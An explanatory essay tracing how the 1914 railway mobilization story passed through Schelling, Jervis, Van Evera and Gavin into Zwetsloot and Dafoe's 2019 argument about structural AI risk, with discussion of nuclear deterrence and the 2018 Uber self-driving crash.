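# The 1914 railway mobilization example in writing on structural AI risk

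## What is the railway story about 1914?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the railway mobilization of 1914 as an example of a technology that did great harm while working as its makers intended. The example comes from an older argument about the outbreak of the First World War. In that argument, the great powers of Europe had planned to mobilize their armies by railway timetable, and in the last days of July 1914 the timetables left governments too little time and too few options to keep a Balkan quarrel from becoming a general war. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) applied the argument to AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for the law and security site Lawfare.

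### How an army moved by rail

The continental powers of 1914 relied on conscription. A young man served for two or three years and then remained a reservist for years afterwards, so in peacetime a state kept only part of its army in uniform. Mobilization meant calling up the reservists, equipping them at their depots, and moving the whole force to where the general staff (the officers who plan a war) wanted it on the frontier. Military writers often call the move to the frontier "concentration", but accounts of July 1914 usually use "mobilization" for the whole process.

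In the war of 1870 against France, Prussia used railways to move nearly half a million men to their assembly areas in 11 days, following complicated timetables and cutting back civilian traffic, according to HistoryNet. Bruno Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives, says that 462,000 German troops faced 270,000 French troops on the frontier, and that the Germans had essentially won before the armies met. He quotes figures from the historian Martin van Creveld showing that between 1870 and the eve of the First World War, the capacity of a single line rose from eight trains a day to 40, and that of a double line from 12 to 60.

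Only railways could have moved armies as large as those of 1914. Infantry on foot cover perhaps 20 to 25 kilometres a day. A German military train averaged only 30 kilometres an hour, according to *Railroads Mobilization*, a page from a website on the German army of 1914, but it could run day and night. In about a day it could cover a distance that would have taken marching troops a month. According to *Railroads During Mobilization*, from the same website, the railways had brought forward 2,070,000 German soldiers by mid-August 1914. *German Mobilisation* (1914), a cable item in New Zealand's Evening Post, repeats a similar claim from the German press of two million men and five thousand trains in nineteen days.

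Armies needed railway timetables years in advance because mobilization required so many trains running so close together. One army corps, a formation of roughly 40,000 men, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, according to *The railways of August 1914* (2014), a blog post that quotes the historian Barbara Tuchman. Germany ran a military train every 20 minutes on a double-track line, or at most 72 a day, so a single corps filled such a line for about two days. Germany had some forty corps. With trains that close together, one that broke down or arrived unannounced held up everything behind it. Empty cars also had to get back for the next load, and a long train could unload quickly only at a long platform. Derrick mentions French and Belgian observers who noticed such platforms being built in quiet German villages near the border.

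The staffs therefore did the work beforehand. In Germany, officers called line commanders coordinated the general staff with the railway authorities, and every year they reviewed the military timetable that would replace the civilian one. Tuchman describes a schedule that fixed even the number of axles due to cross a given bridge at a given time. British planners also worried that sudden traffic would jam the network. *A fruitful collaboration*, a study of how the British army prepared its move to France, quotes an earlier writer who correctly guessed that the managers of one English railway already had a secret timetable for mobilization.

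*Germany Military Railways At War* describes how the German railways passed under military command once the order came. Raúl M's *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914* reproduces an account from the 1930s in which a Major During says the peacetime timetable kept running for the first two days of mobilization. Most of the army travelled between the fifth day and the fourteenth.

Russia was slower to mobilize than Germany, but not obviously slower than Austria-Hungary. 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014), an encyclopedia article, counts 13 Russian tracks leading to the enemy borderlands, eight of them usable in both directions at once, against 32 railway connections on the German and Austro-Hungarian side. It estimates that Russia needed a month or more to assemble its troops, at least twice as long as its opponents. But Manfried Rauchensteiner reports in *The First World War*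 that Austria-Hungary could send 153 trains to its deployment zones while Russia could run 260 or more a day, and that Austro-Hungarian railway experts expected their side to fall further and further behind from the fifteenth day.

The German war plan depended on that gap. It is usually called the Schlieffen Plan, after the chief of staff who drew up the main version in 1905 and 1906. The plan sent most of the army west through Belgium, allowed six weeks to defeat France, and only then moved the troops east to face the Russians (Sass 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*).

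### From Sarajevo to British entry

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance, while France, Russia and Britain belonged to a looser grouping, the Entente. The historian Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in 1914-1918-online, begins with 28 June, when Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo.

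For more than three weeks little happened in public. On 5 July an Austro-Hungarian envoy arrived in Berlin, and Kaiser Wilhelm II promised German support even if the affair led to war with Russia, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". On 7 July all the ministers in Vienna except the Hungarian prime minister agreed to provoke a war with Serbia by sending it demands it could not accept. They kept the plan quiet, partly because many soldiers were away on harvest leave and partly because the French president was about to visit Russia. At 6 p.m. on 23 July, when the president was on a ship home, Austria-Hungary's minister in Belgrade handed over the ultimatum and gave Serbia forty-eight hours to reply. Serbia accepted almost all of it, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations.

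After that the crisis moved quickly:

- 25–26 July: Russia decided on preparatory military measures in four districts and put them into force early on the 26th. Its leaders insisted that these did not make war unavoidable.
- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and bombarded Belgrade.
- 29 July: In the evening Tsar Nicholas II cancelled a general mobilization, to the dismay of his foreign minister.
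- 30 July: The Tsar changed his mind and agreed to general mobilization. Rickard (2007), in *30 July 1914*, notes that the public announcement came a day later, which is why some chronologies date the Russian mobilization to the 31st.
- 31 July: Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization too. Germany declared a "state of danger of war", which Rickard (2007), in *31 July 1914*, describes as the first step towards mobilizing, and demanded that Russia stand its army down.
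- 1 August: The German demand ran out at noon without a Russian reply. France ordered mobilization at 3.40 p.m. and Germany at 5 p.m., and at 7.10 p.m. Germany declared war on Russia. These times come from *On This Day*, which draws on an old British chronology of the war. The Kaiser's order, which German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* reprints, set 2 August as the first day of mobilization.
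- 2 August: German troops entered Luxembourg. The first units went in without waiting for their reservists.
- 3 August: Germany declared war on France.
- 4 August: German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

Four powers ordered general mobilization between the afternoon of 30 July and the afternoon of 1 August. Martel (2014) argues in *The month that changed the world* that the choice between war and peace was still undecided at the end of that period. The railway story is mainly about those two days. It covers much less about Berlin's promise of 5 July or Vienna's decision of 7 July, both made weeks before the troop trains ran.

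### The story and its four claims

In the usual story, any state that mobilized late would lose, the mobilization plans were too intricate to alter or halt, and each state's mobilization forced the next to follow. Francis Gavin gives a clear version in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a 2017 book chapter on whether the story holds any lessons for cyber conflict. He has reservations about it because historians have challenged the older view that strict adherence to schedules caused the war, and he concludes that railways did not cause the war. His version contains four separate claims.

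1. Speed. A state that mobilized late would be at a serious disadvantage. Germany in particular had to be ready sooner than France and much sooner than Russia, or its plan for fighting both would fail. From this Gavin derives a strong incentive for every state to move first in a crisis, which cut short the time that diplomacy had to work.
2. All-or-nothing plans. The staffs had worked out one huge movement in which every train depended on the others. A government could order the whole of it or none of it. It could not order half, or send the army against a different enemy, without throwing the schedule into confusion.
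3. Irreversibility. Once hundreds of thousands of men were on the move, a government could not call them back. Gavin's wording is milder than that: he calls the movements hard to reverse or alter. paulham, in *War by train timetable*, a newsletter essay, likewise calls the trains difficult to stop, "though not technically impossible".
4. Interlocking between states. When one country mobilized, its neighbours had to do the same or lie open to defeat. Russia's order put pressure on Germany, whose plan counted on using the weeks before Russia was ready. Germany's plan then brought in France and Belgium, and the invasion of Belgium brought in Britain.

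People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but some could be true and others false. The all-or-nothing claim is about the choice a government faces before it gives the order, while the irreversibility claim is about the days after. A staff might be able to stop its trains but unable to send half of them somewhere else. The speed claim could be true even if every plan were flexible, because flexibility doesn't make up for a late start. It also matters how strong a version of each claim an argument needs. Telling a minister on the evening of 31 July that the trains could not be stopped would be very different from telling him that stopping them would be disruptive.

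Unlike the other claims, the interlocking claim isn't purely about railways. It also depends on the alliances and on a German plan that attacked France first even when the quarrel lay in the east. Russia could in principle mobilize and then hold its army at the frontier while diplomats talked, which is roughly what Russian leaders said they were doing. Germany relied on the same technology but had much less room to wait, because each week its army spent at the frontier would have reduced the head start over Russia on which its plan depended.

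The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the strong version famous. He described the war as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line that Derrick quotes. The catchphrase comes from a short 1969 book and *War by Time-Table*, the essay Taylor drew from the same material. Historians dispute the idea. Robert Jervis calls it a vexed question in his introduction to *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), and David Stevenson's *War by timetable?* (1999), on the railway race before 1914, adds a question mark to Taylor's phrase.

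The railway story is relevant to AI because, if it is right, it describes harm that came from neither accident nor misuse. Accident risk is the risk of harm from a technology behaving in ways its makers did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from a person using a technology unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. In the story, the trains ran as their planners intended, and nobody had to use them for a bad purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the story to illustrate a "structural" source of harm, in which a technology changes the incentives under which people decide. The question is whether 1914 is an example of this, or whether the blame belongs with military staffs who planned rigidly and told their ministers too little, or with leaders who understood the risk of a general war and accepted it.

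## How did the story pass from history into theories of technology and war?

Taylor's phrase about railway timetables dates from 1969, but an American economist had used the same railway example in a theory of nuclear crises three years earlier, so the version political scientists use did not start with Taylor. They changed the example considerably as they passed it on, and they disagree about how much the railways were to blame.

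### Trains that were dangerous to stop

In the chapter "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm" of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asks how a crisis between nuclear powers could become a war because each side feared that the other would move first. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints long extracts from the chapter.

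Schelling writes that railways and army reserves meshed into a single mobilization mechanism that was hard to stop, because a pause anywhere would jam everything else, as it would at Grand Central station in the rush hour. He also thought stopping was dangerous. A country prepared for war by the same steps it would take to start one, and its enemy saw those steps as the start of a war.

In July 1914, each of Russia's options for mobilizing would make either Germany or Russia itself less safe. Full mobilization was a sensible precaution against a German attack, but it would threaten Germany and might provoke the Germans to mobilize in return. Partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary would not threaten Germany, but it would leave Russia open to attack because the Russians could not convert it into a full one later.

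Schelling thought this effect of railways depended on geography. If a hundred miles of rough water had separated every country from its most worrying enemy, he argued, defenders could have caught the troopships at sea and fought the survivors on the beaches, and the technology of the First World War would have favoured the country under attack. In his account, the danger came from the combination of railways, reserve armies and land frontiers.

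He cared about 1914 because he saw the same problem in nuclear bombers. When radar warns of an attack, the bombers must take off or risk destruction on the ground. Once in the air they should head for their targets, since circling wastes fuel they will need if the war is real. If the alarm turns out to be false and the government calls them back, they land short of fuel, with tired crews and no longer synchronized, and for a while the force is weaker than if it had stayed on the ground. A government that knows this has a reason to let the attack go ahead. The procedures can "coerce" a decision, as he puts it, unless planners give up some efficiency so that the aircraft can return in good order. Missiles that could not stay fuelled for long would create the same pressure, as would a population that could not stay in shelters for long.

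Strategists call this problem crisis instability. In Cold War usage, according to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), a crisis was stable if one side's moves reduced the other side's incentives to do something dangerous, such as starting the war. Vulnerable weapons made a crisis unstable because they invited attack. Even a strong state can be in an unstable position. Schelling says that if one aircraft can destroy 45 on an airfield, catching the enemy's aircraft on the ground matters much more than having more aircraft. His remedy was weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, because a government that has them can wait when it is unsure what the enemy is doing. He allowed that a little instability might be useful, since people sit more carefully in a canoe than in a rowboat.

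He took the history from the books then appearing on the war. He partly blamed ignorance, quoting the historian Michael Howard on how little national leaders understood the mobilization systems they relied on. On this account, a government that knew its own timetable might have done better.

### 1914 without the railways

Robert Jervis, who later called the timetable question vexed, left railways out of his best-known account of 1914. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he tries to explain why states content with what they have may still arm against one another and even fight. He starts from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone, but one who suspects that another is about to chase a rabbit will probably chase one too, because otherwise he may get nothing.

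States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. This can cause trouble even when nobody wants a war. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

One of Jervis's illustrations is a railway, though not one from 1914. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed whether to build a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

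In Jervis's theory, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state's neighbours can tell its defensive forces from offensive ones. When attack is easier, a state that expects war has a reason to strike first. On this point Jervis cites Schelling's earlier work on the fear of surprise attack.

He then applies the theory to 1914. Bismarck had won quick and fairly cheap wars, and Europeans expected the next war to be similar. States therefore looked for allies in peacetime and reacted sharply when a rival spent more on arms. Once war seemed likely, both sides believed that whoever moved first could push far enough into enemy territory to disrupt the enemy's mobilization. Each also knew that the other believed this, which made waiting look more dangerous. At sea, by contrast, submarines, mines and coastal guns protected a fleet in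 its own waters, so the navies began the war by preparing to defend themselves.

The armies were wrong to think that attackers had the advantage, because trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favored defenders. Jervis writes that if governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He claims only that time pressure would then not have contributed to the war, not that the war would certainly have been prevented. In this account, the danger came mostly from the armies' shared mistake, but also from geography. Germany could not hold off France and Russia together, so even a Germany with no wish to expand would almost have had to adopt something like the Schlieffen Plan.

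A later article, *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, ranks this one among the most important international relations works of recent decades. Many students in the field have presumably read the earlier article's account of 1914, which doesn't mention timetables.

### Timetables as a symptom

Stephen Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) tested this kind of argument against published documents from the crisis. His "cult of the offensive" was the belief, common among European officers and civilians before 1914, that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. He thinks the belief was badly wrong, and he lists railways among the inventions that had strengthened defenders, along with repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire.

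That is nearly the reverse of the usual story. He does not explain it there, but the likely reason is that a defender can rush reserves on its own railways to wherever the attack comes, while the attacker has to walk forward from the last station it controls.

American strategists had long assumed that the war was pre-emptive, Van Evera notes, without making clear whether or how that was true. Among those he names are Schelling, Jervis and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. He defines a pre-emptive war as one in which a state moves because whoever moves first gains, and a preventive war as one in which a state attacks because it expects the balance of power to turn against it. Mobilizing can count as moving first if it sets off the events that bring war. How strong the incentive is depends on three things:

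- how secretly a state can act;
- how much a secret start would change the ratio of forces;
- how much territory that change would allow it to take or hold.

If any of the three is zero, there is nothing to gain by hurrying.

Leaders in 1914 often talked as though there was a lot to gain by mobilizing first. General Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists. Russian officials feared that Germany could call up much of its army quietly, by personal notices, and hoped to keep their own general mobilization quiet too. But Van Evera estimates that a state could gain two to four days at most by going first, because rivals detected most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two.

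Some of Van Evera's evidence counts against his argument. Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought that Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner. Russia openly announced its partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. Van Evera admits that he has to infer motives from scarce testimony, and he concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure". He argues that it was also partly preventive, since leaders in Berlin and Vienna expected their position to get worse.

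Van Evera treats the railway schedules as a result of the cult of the offensive. Russian officers believed that Germany would attack if Russia fought Austria-Hungary, and that whoever mobilized first would have the upper hand. They thought a plan to mobilize on the Austrian frontier alone was dangerous, so they did not prepare one. Van Evera argues that if the staffs had known how strong defenders were, they would have been drawn to flexible plans for single frontiers, and the war might have stayed in the Balkans or Eastern Europe. The cult also made any last-minute change of plan look reckless, which gave military planners more power over ministers.

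He even calls the role of the inflexible Russian plans "overblown". Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew about the general one. If that is right, even perfectly flexible Russian plans would not have prevented the war.

The outbreak of war in 1914 was an established case for trying out theories by 1985. That year *Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an issue of the journal *World Politics*, had three essays applying theory to security, including Van Evera's "Why Cooperation Failed in 1914".

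### A historian tries the analogy on cyber weapons

Gavin begins his chapter by remarking that policymakers in a crisis think of Munich in 1938, while scholars of international relations are more likely to think of July 1914. He says that much of the scholars' vocabulary draws on that case, including the security dilemma, inadvertent escalation and the cult of the offensive. The chapter appeared in George Perkovich and Ariel Levite's edited collection *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), which sets out fourteen historical analogies for cyber weapons. The collection came out sixteen months before the Lawfare article on AI.

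He is a historian who uses the analogy but distrusts it. Two technologies a century apart differ in too many ways to be compared neatly. Historians also keep revising their accounts. Political scientists do not always keep up, and many of them still base their analogies on the work of Fritz Fischer, the West German historian best known for arguing that Germany's leaders sought the war. Later historians have contested and even discredited many of his arguments.

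The complaint applies to some parts of Van Evera's argument more than others. Many of the quotations in Van Evera's pages on German expansion and German fears of decline come from Fischer's *War of Illusions*. His pages on pre-emption rely mostly on memoirs and on older documentary histories by Luigi Albertini and Bernadotte Schmitt. So his argument about pre-emption, which is closest to the railway story, depends less on Fischer than his argument about preventive war does.

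Gavin adds a slower pressure to those of the crisis week. Russia was building railways, and German leaders could see their head start disappearing within a few years. If they thought war was coming anyway, they had a reason to prefer it in 1914. In this account, the railways encouraged leaders to choose war, rather than trapping leaders who wanted peace.

Gavin finds four similarities between railways and cyber capabilities. Both mainly support other forces, since trains mattered because of the soldiers they delivered and a cyber attack cannot occupy a country. Both first mattered as civilian technologies that transformed the economy, so military and civilian uses are sometimes hard to tell apart. Both brought societies into closer contact, which can give countries a stake in peace but also creates friction. Both also leave decision-makers less time in a crisis, which puts them under more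 pressure.

Gavin thinks the biggest difference is in mobilization. With railways, it is fairly clear who is mobilizing, how and for what purpose. Tracks and rolling stock are expensive and easy to count, and no state can launch an anonymous attack by train. Cyber capabilities are easy to hide and very hard to measure before someone uses them. Their owners, who need not be states, can alter them during a fight, whereas a general staff could not easily change a railway timetable. Gavin calls the analogy an imperfect fit at best. He mentions that when the consulting firm Booz Allen looked for historical parallels to cyber attacks, it chose cases such as epidemics, wildfires and the 2004 tsunami, but not July 1914.

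The contrast probably overstates how easy railway mobilization was to observe and interpret. Van Evera shows that Russian and French leaders feared a secret German mobilization, even if real secrecy lasted only hours. Schelling argued that the purpose of a mobilization was unclear because preparing to defend and preparing to attack looked the same.

Gavin blames the war on political rivalries rather than railways. He lists German ambitions, France's wish to recover Alsace and Lorraine, Austro-Hungarian fear of Serbian nationalism, and Russian designs on the lands of the declining Ottoman Empire. He thinks theorists have spent too much effort on whether a weapon favours attack or defence, and have been too quick to predict war or peace from the answer. He concedes that new military capabilities, including railways, may have made governments readier to gamble by leading them to expect a short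 war.

There is a difficulty with this, which he partly raises himself. The same rivalries existed during the crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911, over Bosnia in 1908–09, and in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and none of those led to a war among the great powers. Neither the rivalries nor the railways, which also existed in 1912, can alone explain why July 1914 ended differently.

Gavin's last argument is about institutions and does not depend on settling the cause of the war. Europe in 1914 was "under-institutionalized", he writes. Armies could move much faster than before, but governments had not become any better at sharing and weighing information. Rivals had few opportunities to negotiate a stand-down. Allies often withheld information from each other, as did soldiers and ministers within a single government. Gavin imagines a Europe with something like the United Nations, NATO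 and the American National Security Council. He thinks such bodies might have kept the rivalries from turning into a general war, even if they could not have resolved them. The claim is modest and he has no way to test it, but it suggests a remedy that does not require changing the technology. He recommends the same approach for cyber weapons, where states can do little about the underlying politics but can improve their ability to handle a flood of unreliable information in a crisis.

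### The last step, to 2019

Citations connect the theorists up to this point. Jervis cites Schelling, Van Evera cites them both, and Gavin cites Van Evera. The link from them to writing on AI is less certain and has to be inferred, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe credit the railway story to a "prominent interpretation" and name no author in their text.

It is reasonable to infer that the railway example reached Zwetsloot and Dafoe through political science. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in the field at Yale, and Dafoe had done research on the motives for war. One question they want people to ask about a new technology is whether it makes defensive actions harder to tell from offensive ones, which is one of the two conditions in Jervis's theory. Still, they could have found the example in many places, including Tuchman's and Taylor's books.

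How much support the literature gives the AI example depends on which version of the railway story the example relies on. Jervis explains the rush to war in 1914 without referring to railways. Van Evera thinks the timetables followed from a false belief about warfare, and Gavin denies that railways caused the war. Schelling comes closest to supporting the AI example, which needs a technology that worked as intended and still left governments with worse choices. But even he blamed the trains only in combination with reserve armies and land frontiers.

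## What did Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim with the example in 2019?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed the railways in three sentences. Their article, which Lawfare published on 11 February 2019, is mainly about how people working on AI policy categorized AI's risks. By then, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and the US Congress had set up a commission on AI and national security. The prevailing approach was to divide the risks into accidents and misuse. Maas (2018), for instance, loosely grouped the challenges of governing AI into "(ab)use" and "accident".

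### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought it useful to analyze both misuse and accidents. Analysts of misuse worried about faked video and drones used as flying bombs, and had started a debate on whether researchers should review sensitive work before publishing it. Analysts of accidents worried about failures such as a self-driving car misreading the road. They wanted systems whose workings people can inspect and that do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

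Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the misuse and accident views both tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that did something unintended. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for those at fault. If the chain is longer, governments are missing chances to intervene earlier.

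Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the earlier links in the causal chain "structure", meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. They want analysts to ask how AI might change that structure and how the existing structure affects people's decisions about AI. The railway example is about a technology changing the structure.

### Three sentences about 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe open the passage by asking how technology contributed to the harms of the First World War. They answer in one long sentence, and most of its phrases limit the claim.

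Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute the view to a "prominent interpretation" and do not endorse it. It was certainly prominent, though historians already disputed it.

In this interpretation, the railways required "speedy and all-or-nothing" decisions because of their "interlocking schedules". This includes two of the four claims in the usual story, speed and all-or-nothing plans, but not irreversibility.

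The word "interlocking" is ambiguous. Gavin uses it for the plans of different states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply it to schedules and give it as the reason decisions were all-or-nothing, which better fits the trains within one country's plan, since each depended on the rest. They may have meant both. A general staff could in principle have written a better timetable for its own country, but no government alone could have stopped the states' plans from triggering one another. The latter problem is much closer to what the article is about.

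Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the railways a "contributing factor" in the "outbreak and scope" of the war, and don't claim that there would have been peace without them. The claim about scope is easier to defend than the one about outbreak. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia before any great power had ordered general mobilization, so the railways may not explain why that war began. They could still help explain why it spread to Belgium a week later.

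The sentence ends with the claim that the war, "many argue", was largely the result of "defensive decisions and uncertainty". I think the example depends most on this clause. If governments acted out of fear, a technology that made the fear more urgent could have done harm that nobody intended. If some of them wanted the war, the trains were a means of getting it, and the example starts to look like misuse, which in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense doesn't require malice.

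In the third sentence, Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians and political scientists still debate how important the railways were, but they don't concede any debate about whether the decisions were defensive. They then write that the example "illustrates the broader point" that technologies "could have potentially far-reaching negative effects" even when nobody misuses them and they behave as intended.

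### What a doubtful example can still do

A claim that something *could* happen doesn't strictly need a historical case, since a coherent invented story would be enough. The broader point would therefore hold even if historians agreed that the railways had no effect on the July crisis. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Clarke and Whittlestone that builds on the 2019 article, makes the same general point with another real example, fossil fuels, which changed the climate while working as intended and without anyone deliberately misusing them.

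The 1914 example persuades people because they think it really happened, and to governments that were not unusually incompetent. Unlike the fossil fuel example, it includes a few days in which waiting seemed more dangerous than acting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss nuclear and cyber crises, where the worry is this same pressure to act, but they offer no other historical case of it. If the history is wrong on this point, their crisis examples have only theory to support them.

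For the example to hold, the trains must have worked as planned, leaders must have believed that delay would put their country at a disadvantage, and that belief must have affected what they did. The railways need not have been the main cause of the war. Even if all of this is true, Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose the case because it fits, so it doesn't show how often technologies have such effects. Estimating that would also require looking at crises that ended in peace.

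Gavin is fairly relaxed about imperfect analogies. He cites the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, who compared teaching people to use history with sex education, since people will do it anyway and one might as well help them do it more safely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some precautions, and they recommend bringing historians and social scientists into AI policy because those scholars study how outcomes such as war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. Historians could also help assess whether the war of 1914 came about that way.

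### One agent, and the slope

Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrast structure with "agency". In the misuse view, the chance of harm could be greatly reduced if a malicious person had different motives, different incentives or no access to the technology. In the accident view, it could be greatly reduced if an engineer were more patient, competent or careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations, changing a single agent in this way would leave the level of risk basically the same.

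This suggests what could be called a one-agent test, which is to ask whether the risk would remain if a single agent had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not offer it as a formal test, and it would be a loose one because the answer depends partly on who counts as an agent. Replacing one railway officer in 1914 would presumably have changed nothing, while replacing a chief of staff or a whole government might have changed a lot.

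Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off. Clarke and Whittlestone explain that many people might trigger the avalanche, so preventing it by dealing with triggers means stopping all of them, which is probably very hard. They add that this is essentially the same idea as AI researcher Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", whose result does not depend much on which particular agents take part.

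The comparison helps explain why the same railways did not turn earlier crises into a general war. A steep slope can hold for years, so those crises don't show that the slope was safe. This also makes the claim hard to disprove, since a steep slope that has held so far has the same record as a gentle one. Anyone who says that the railways made Europe's slope steeper needs evidence besides the war itself, such as what ministers said they would lose by waiting.

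In other respects the avalanche comparison fits 1914 badly. Many hikers could set off an avalanche, but there were only a handful of great powers, and stopping one of them might have mattered a great deal. The powers were also watching each other, and their fear of mobilizing second, which is central to the railway story, has no equivalent in an avalanche.

### Nuclear forces that an enemy can find

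The article's main example of AI changing the structure is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI, along with other new technologies, might let a state collect and process enough data to track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe, and perhaps to destroy them. A rival that feared this would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war, whether or not the fighting involved any AI systems.

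This is Schelling's argument about bombers on an airfield, with a new reason why the weapons are vulnerable. Cold War strategists distinguished this kind of crisis stability from arms-race stability. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* describes arms-race stability as a situation in which building a weapon encouraged the other side to build fewer or less dangerous ones. The nuclear case in the 2019 article is about crises, though a state worried about its submarines would presumably build more weapons as well.

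This case is the closest in the article to the railway passage. In both, the technology does what its makers intended, and people who want only to be safe have a reason to move first. In both, a mistaken belief can also be enough to make them act. The armies in Jervis's account of 1914 were wrong about the advantage of attacking, and a government might likewise escalate because it wrongly believed its submarines were visible.

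A state that mobilized a few days late in 1914 still had its army, but if an enemy can find a state's nuclear forces, a single strike might destroy that state's ability to retaliate. The pressure to go first could therefore be much stronger than it was in 1914. However, nobody has seen this happen, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that "it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention cyber operations as a similar case. Many people worry that AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks in advance. Their remaining examples don't involve a crisis. AI could lead to monopolies if it favours big companies, to job losses if it makes replacing workers more attractive, and to less privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell. The summary of the article on the website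 of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe directed, includes the nuclear and cyber cases but not the railways.

### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a road accident to illustrate how structure affects AI. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe reply that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the braking off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

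Much of this matches an investigation by Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees and read internal documents. It reported that a product document included a request for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if other drivers were not paying attention, and the human operator was there to deal with real emergencies. Business Insider concluded that the wish to impress the chief executive was only part of the motive. Some employees put more blame on poor communication, saying that one team did not know another had disabled a feature.

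The official findings came out nine months after the Lawfare article, in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its account of the braking is more complicated:

- Uber's own system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay that Uber said it had added because of false alarms.
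- Volvo, which made the car, had fitted it with a separate emergency braking system. This was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle commands from both.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

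The commentators who blamed the car's vision were therefore partly right, and Uber had a technical reason as well as a commercial one for disabling Volvo's brakes. Still, Uber solved the interference problem after the crash by changing the frequency of its radars. It could probably have done so earlier if it had cared more about keeping a second layer of protection, which gives some support to the article's emphasis on incentives.

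The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The investigators thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so the case fails the one-agent test if the test is about this particular crash. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing about the level of risk. The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, and Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Herzberg might have lived if a different operator had been in the car that night, but the cars would have been about as dangerous the next week. A different head of the unit, however, might have kept the second operator, so here too the result depends on which agent one imagines changing.

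Clarke and Whittlestone count the Uber crash as a risk with structural causes, and add that one could also call it an accident because the engineers were partly incompetent. A commenter on their post objected that the engineers had probably known they were making the cars less safe and had chosen to look good instead. The discussion ends with a scale borrowed from law that runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. On the evidence above, Uber seems to fall at recklessness or negligence.

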